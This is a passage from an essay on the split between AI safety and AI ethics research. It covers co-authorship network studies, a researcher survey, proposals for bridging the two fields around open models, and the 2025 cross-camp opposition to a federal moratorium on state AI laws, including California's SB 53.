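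The bridging papers mostly discuss what AI should value and who should govern it, rather than how to engineer it. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None deals with making models robust against attack, a subject that a fifth of disengaged papers cover.

### Who writes papers together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied which researchers work together, using 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of these links were between researchers in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone.

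The overall figure is higher than either field's because a link between the fields counts against both fields' percentages but only once in the total. Out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about 50 would join one of each.

But 47, 36 and 17 add up to 100, so people who work in both fields have no category of their own. By Roytburg and Miller's own count, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51%, had used terms from both. The calculation must have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side, and either way it misses some of the contact between the fields. However, the label "mixed" is broad, because a single ethics keyword makes a safety paper mixed, and a single mixed paper makes its author mixed.

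Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so the divide between the fields explains only a little of this dependence. Most of it arises because a few prolific authors hold any research network together.

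Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, suggest that researchers' methods help keep AI safety and AI ethics apart. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety, ethics and related fields, and interviewed 17. Those with a technical focus worked across disciplines less often than the others and placed less value on research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. Many researchers also said they lacked the time, money or access to participants for such work. A safety researcher who has never done interview research may therefore find little to discuss with someone who relies on it, even if they agree about extinction risk.

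The gap is probably wider than this survey suggests, because Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants through a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together. Roytburg and Miller observe that even this association's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### Three ways to close the gap

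Richards and colleagues describe a conflict between guarding against catastrophe and letting outsiders inspect AI systems. Open models, which anyone can download, are therefore a good test for any plan to unite AI ethics and AI safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the two fields work on shared problems, including open models. Safety researchers mostly study how people could misuse such models, while ethics researchers ask who controls AI and who can afford it. A joint project could look for release methods that limit misuse without concentrating power. Another shared problem is that safeguards can conflict. For example, some methods of reducing toxic language in a model's output have also biased it against marginalised groups. Researchers in both fields also doubt whether the standard tests of AI measure what they are supposed to.

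People can take part in this kind of research without changing their values, and it can produce findings that both sides need. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave out the disputes that made people angry in 2023, which were about funding, ideology, and cases in which one side can win only if the other loses.

Another approach is to assess a risk separately from its politics, as professional risk managers try to do. A hospital prevents infections every day and also plans for earthquakes, without treating either task as a distraction from the other. Its managers estimate how likely and how severe each danger is, then decide whether to accept it, reduce it, insure against it or stop the activity that causes it. For open models, a government would estimate the chance that someone uses one to build a weapon and, separately, the chance that a ban leaves a few companies in control. It is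 fair to ask whether the executives who want a ban would profit from it, but the answer should not affect either estimate.

This would clear up much of the confusion between the interests claim and the question of whether the danger is real. It works less well when people disagree about the probabilities, as they do about an AI takeover. Some critics also say, with some justification, that choosing which dangers to assess is already political. A chart that shows only likelihood and severity leaves out who would suffer and who is responsible, so it would repeat the omission that the distribution claim is about. Risk managers could add that information, but they would still have to decide how much it should affect the ranking.

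Bristow and colleagues want people to stop talking as if there were two camps. Someone might oppose open models because they fear a takeover or because they worry about deepfake pornography, and calling them a "safety" advocate encourages others to make assumptions about their other views. They also recommend being a "surprising validator", someone who publicly agrees with the other side or criticises their own. Their examples include ethics researchers who concede that some of the excitement about AI is justified, and safety researchers who criticise colleagues for dismissing harms short of extinction.

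The data partly support them. Only 32 of more than 3,500 papers were confrontational, and half of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had used the vocabulary of both fields. But most collaborations would stay within one field even if everyone stopped using the labels, because researchers in the two fields have different training, conferences and funding. Bristow and colleagues recognise this, and also recommend testing disputed claims with evidence and building institutions with separate teams for different concerns.

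Shared research seems the most promising of these plans for open models, because it might produce a better way to release them. Clearer estimates and more careful language would help people discuss the choice, but they wouldn't improve the options.

### What both camps backed in 2025

Campaigners have sometimes cooperated without agreeing on a theory. Bristow and colleagues list several earlier examples, including open letters in favor of regulating general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act and legally protecting independent researchers who test AI systems.

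In 2025 both camps opposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had included in a budget bill. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against the ban, and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its version of the ban.

Each side gained something from this. Two state laws took effect on 1 January 2026: an Illinois law that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or job applicants, and California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. As in the Paris Agreement, each concern had its own legal standing, and nobody had to agree on which mattered more. But neither gain was secure, because President Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in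 court.

SB 53 was a compromise between different interests. Its sponsors included the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks from AI, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against economic inequality and concentrated corporate power. The second group shares the AI ethics research community's concern about who controls the technology, though it isn't part of that community.

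People worried about catastrophe got the most from the law. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn about such dangers. People worried about concentrated power got a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and small firms an alternative to the big companies' computers. Unlike the duties on developers, that plan depends on funding from the legislature.

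The law also defines catastrophic risk in decisive terms, as a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition would not cover a thousand wrongful arrests or the gradual loss of trust and jobs in Kasirzadeh's scenario.
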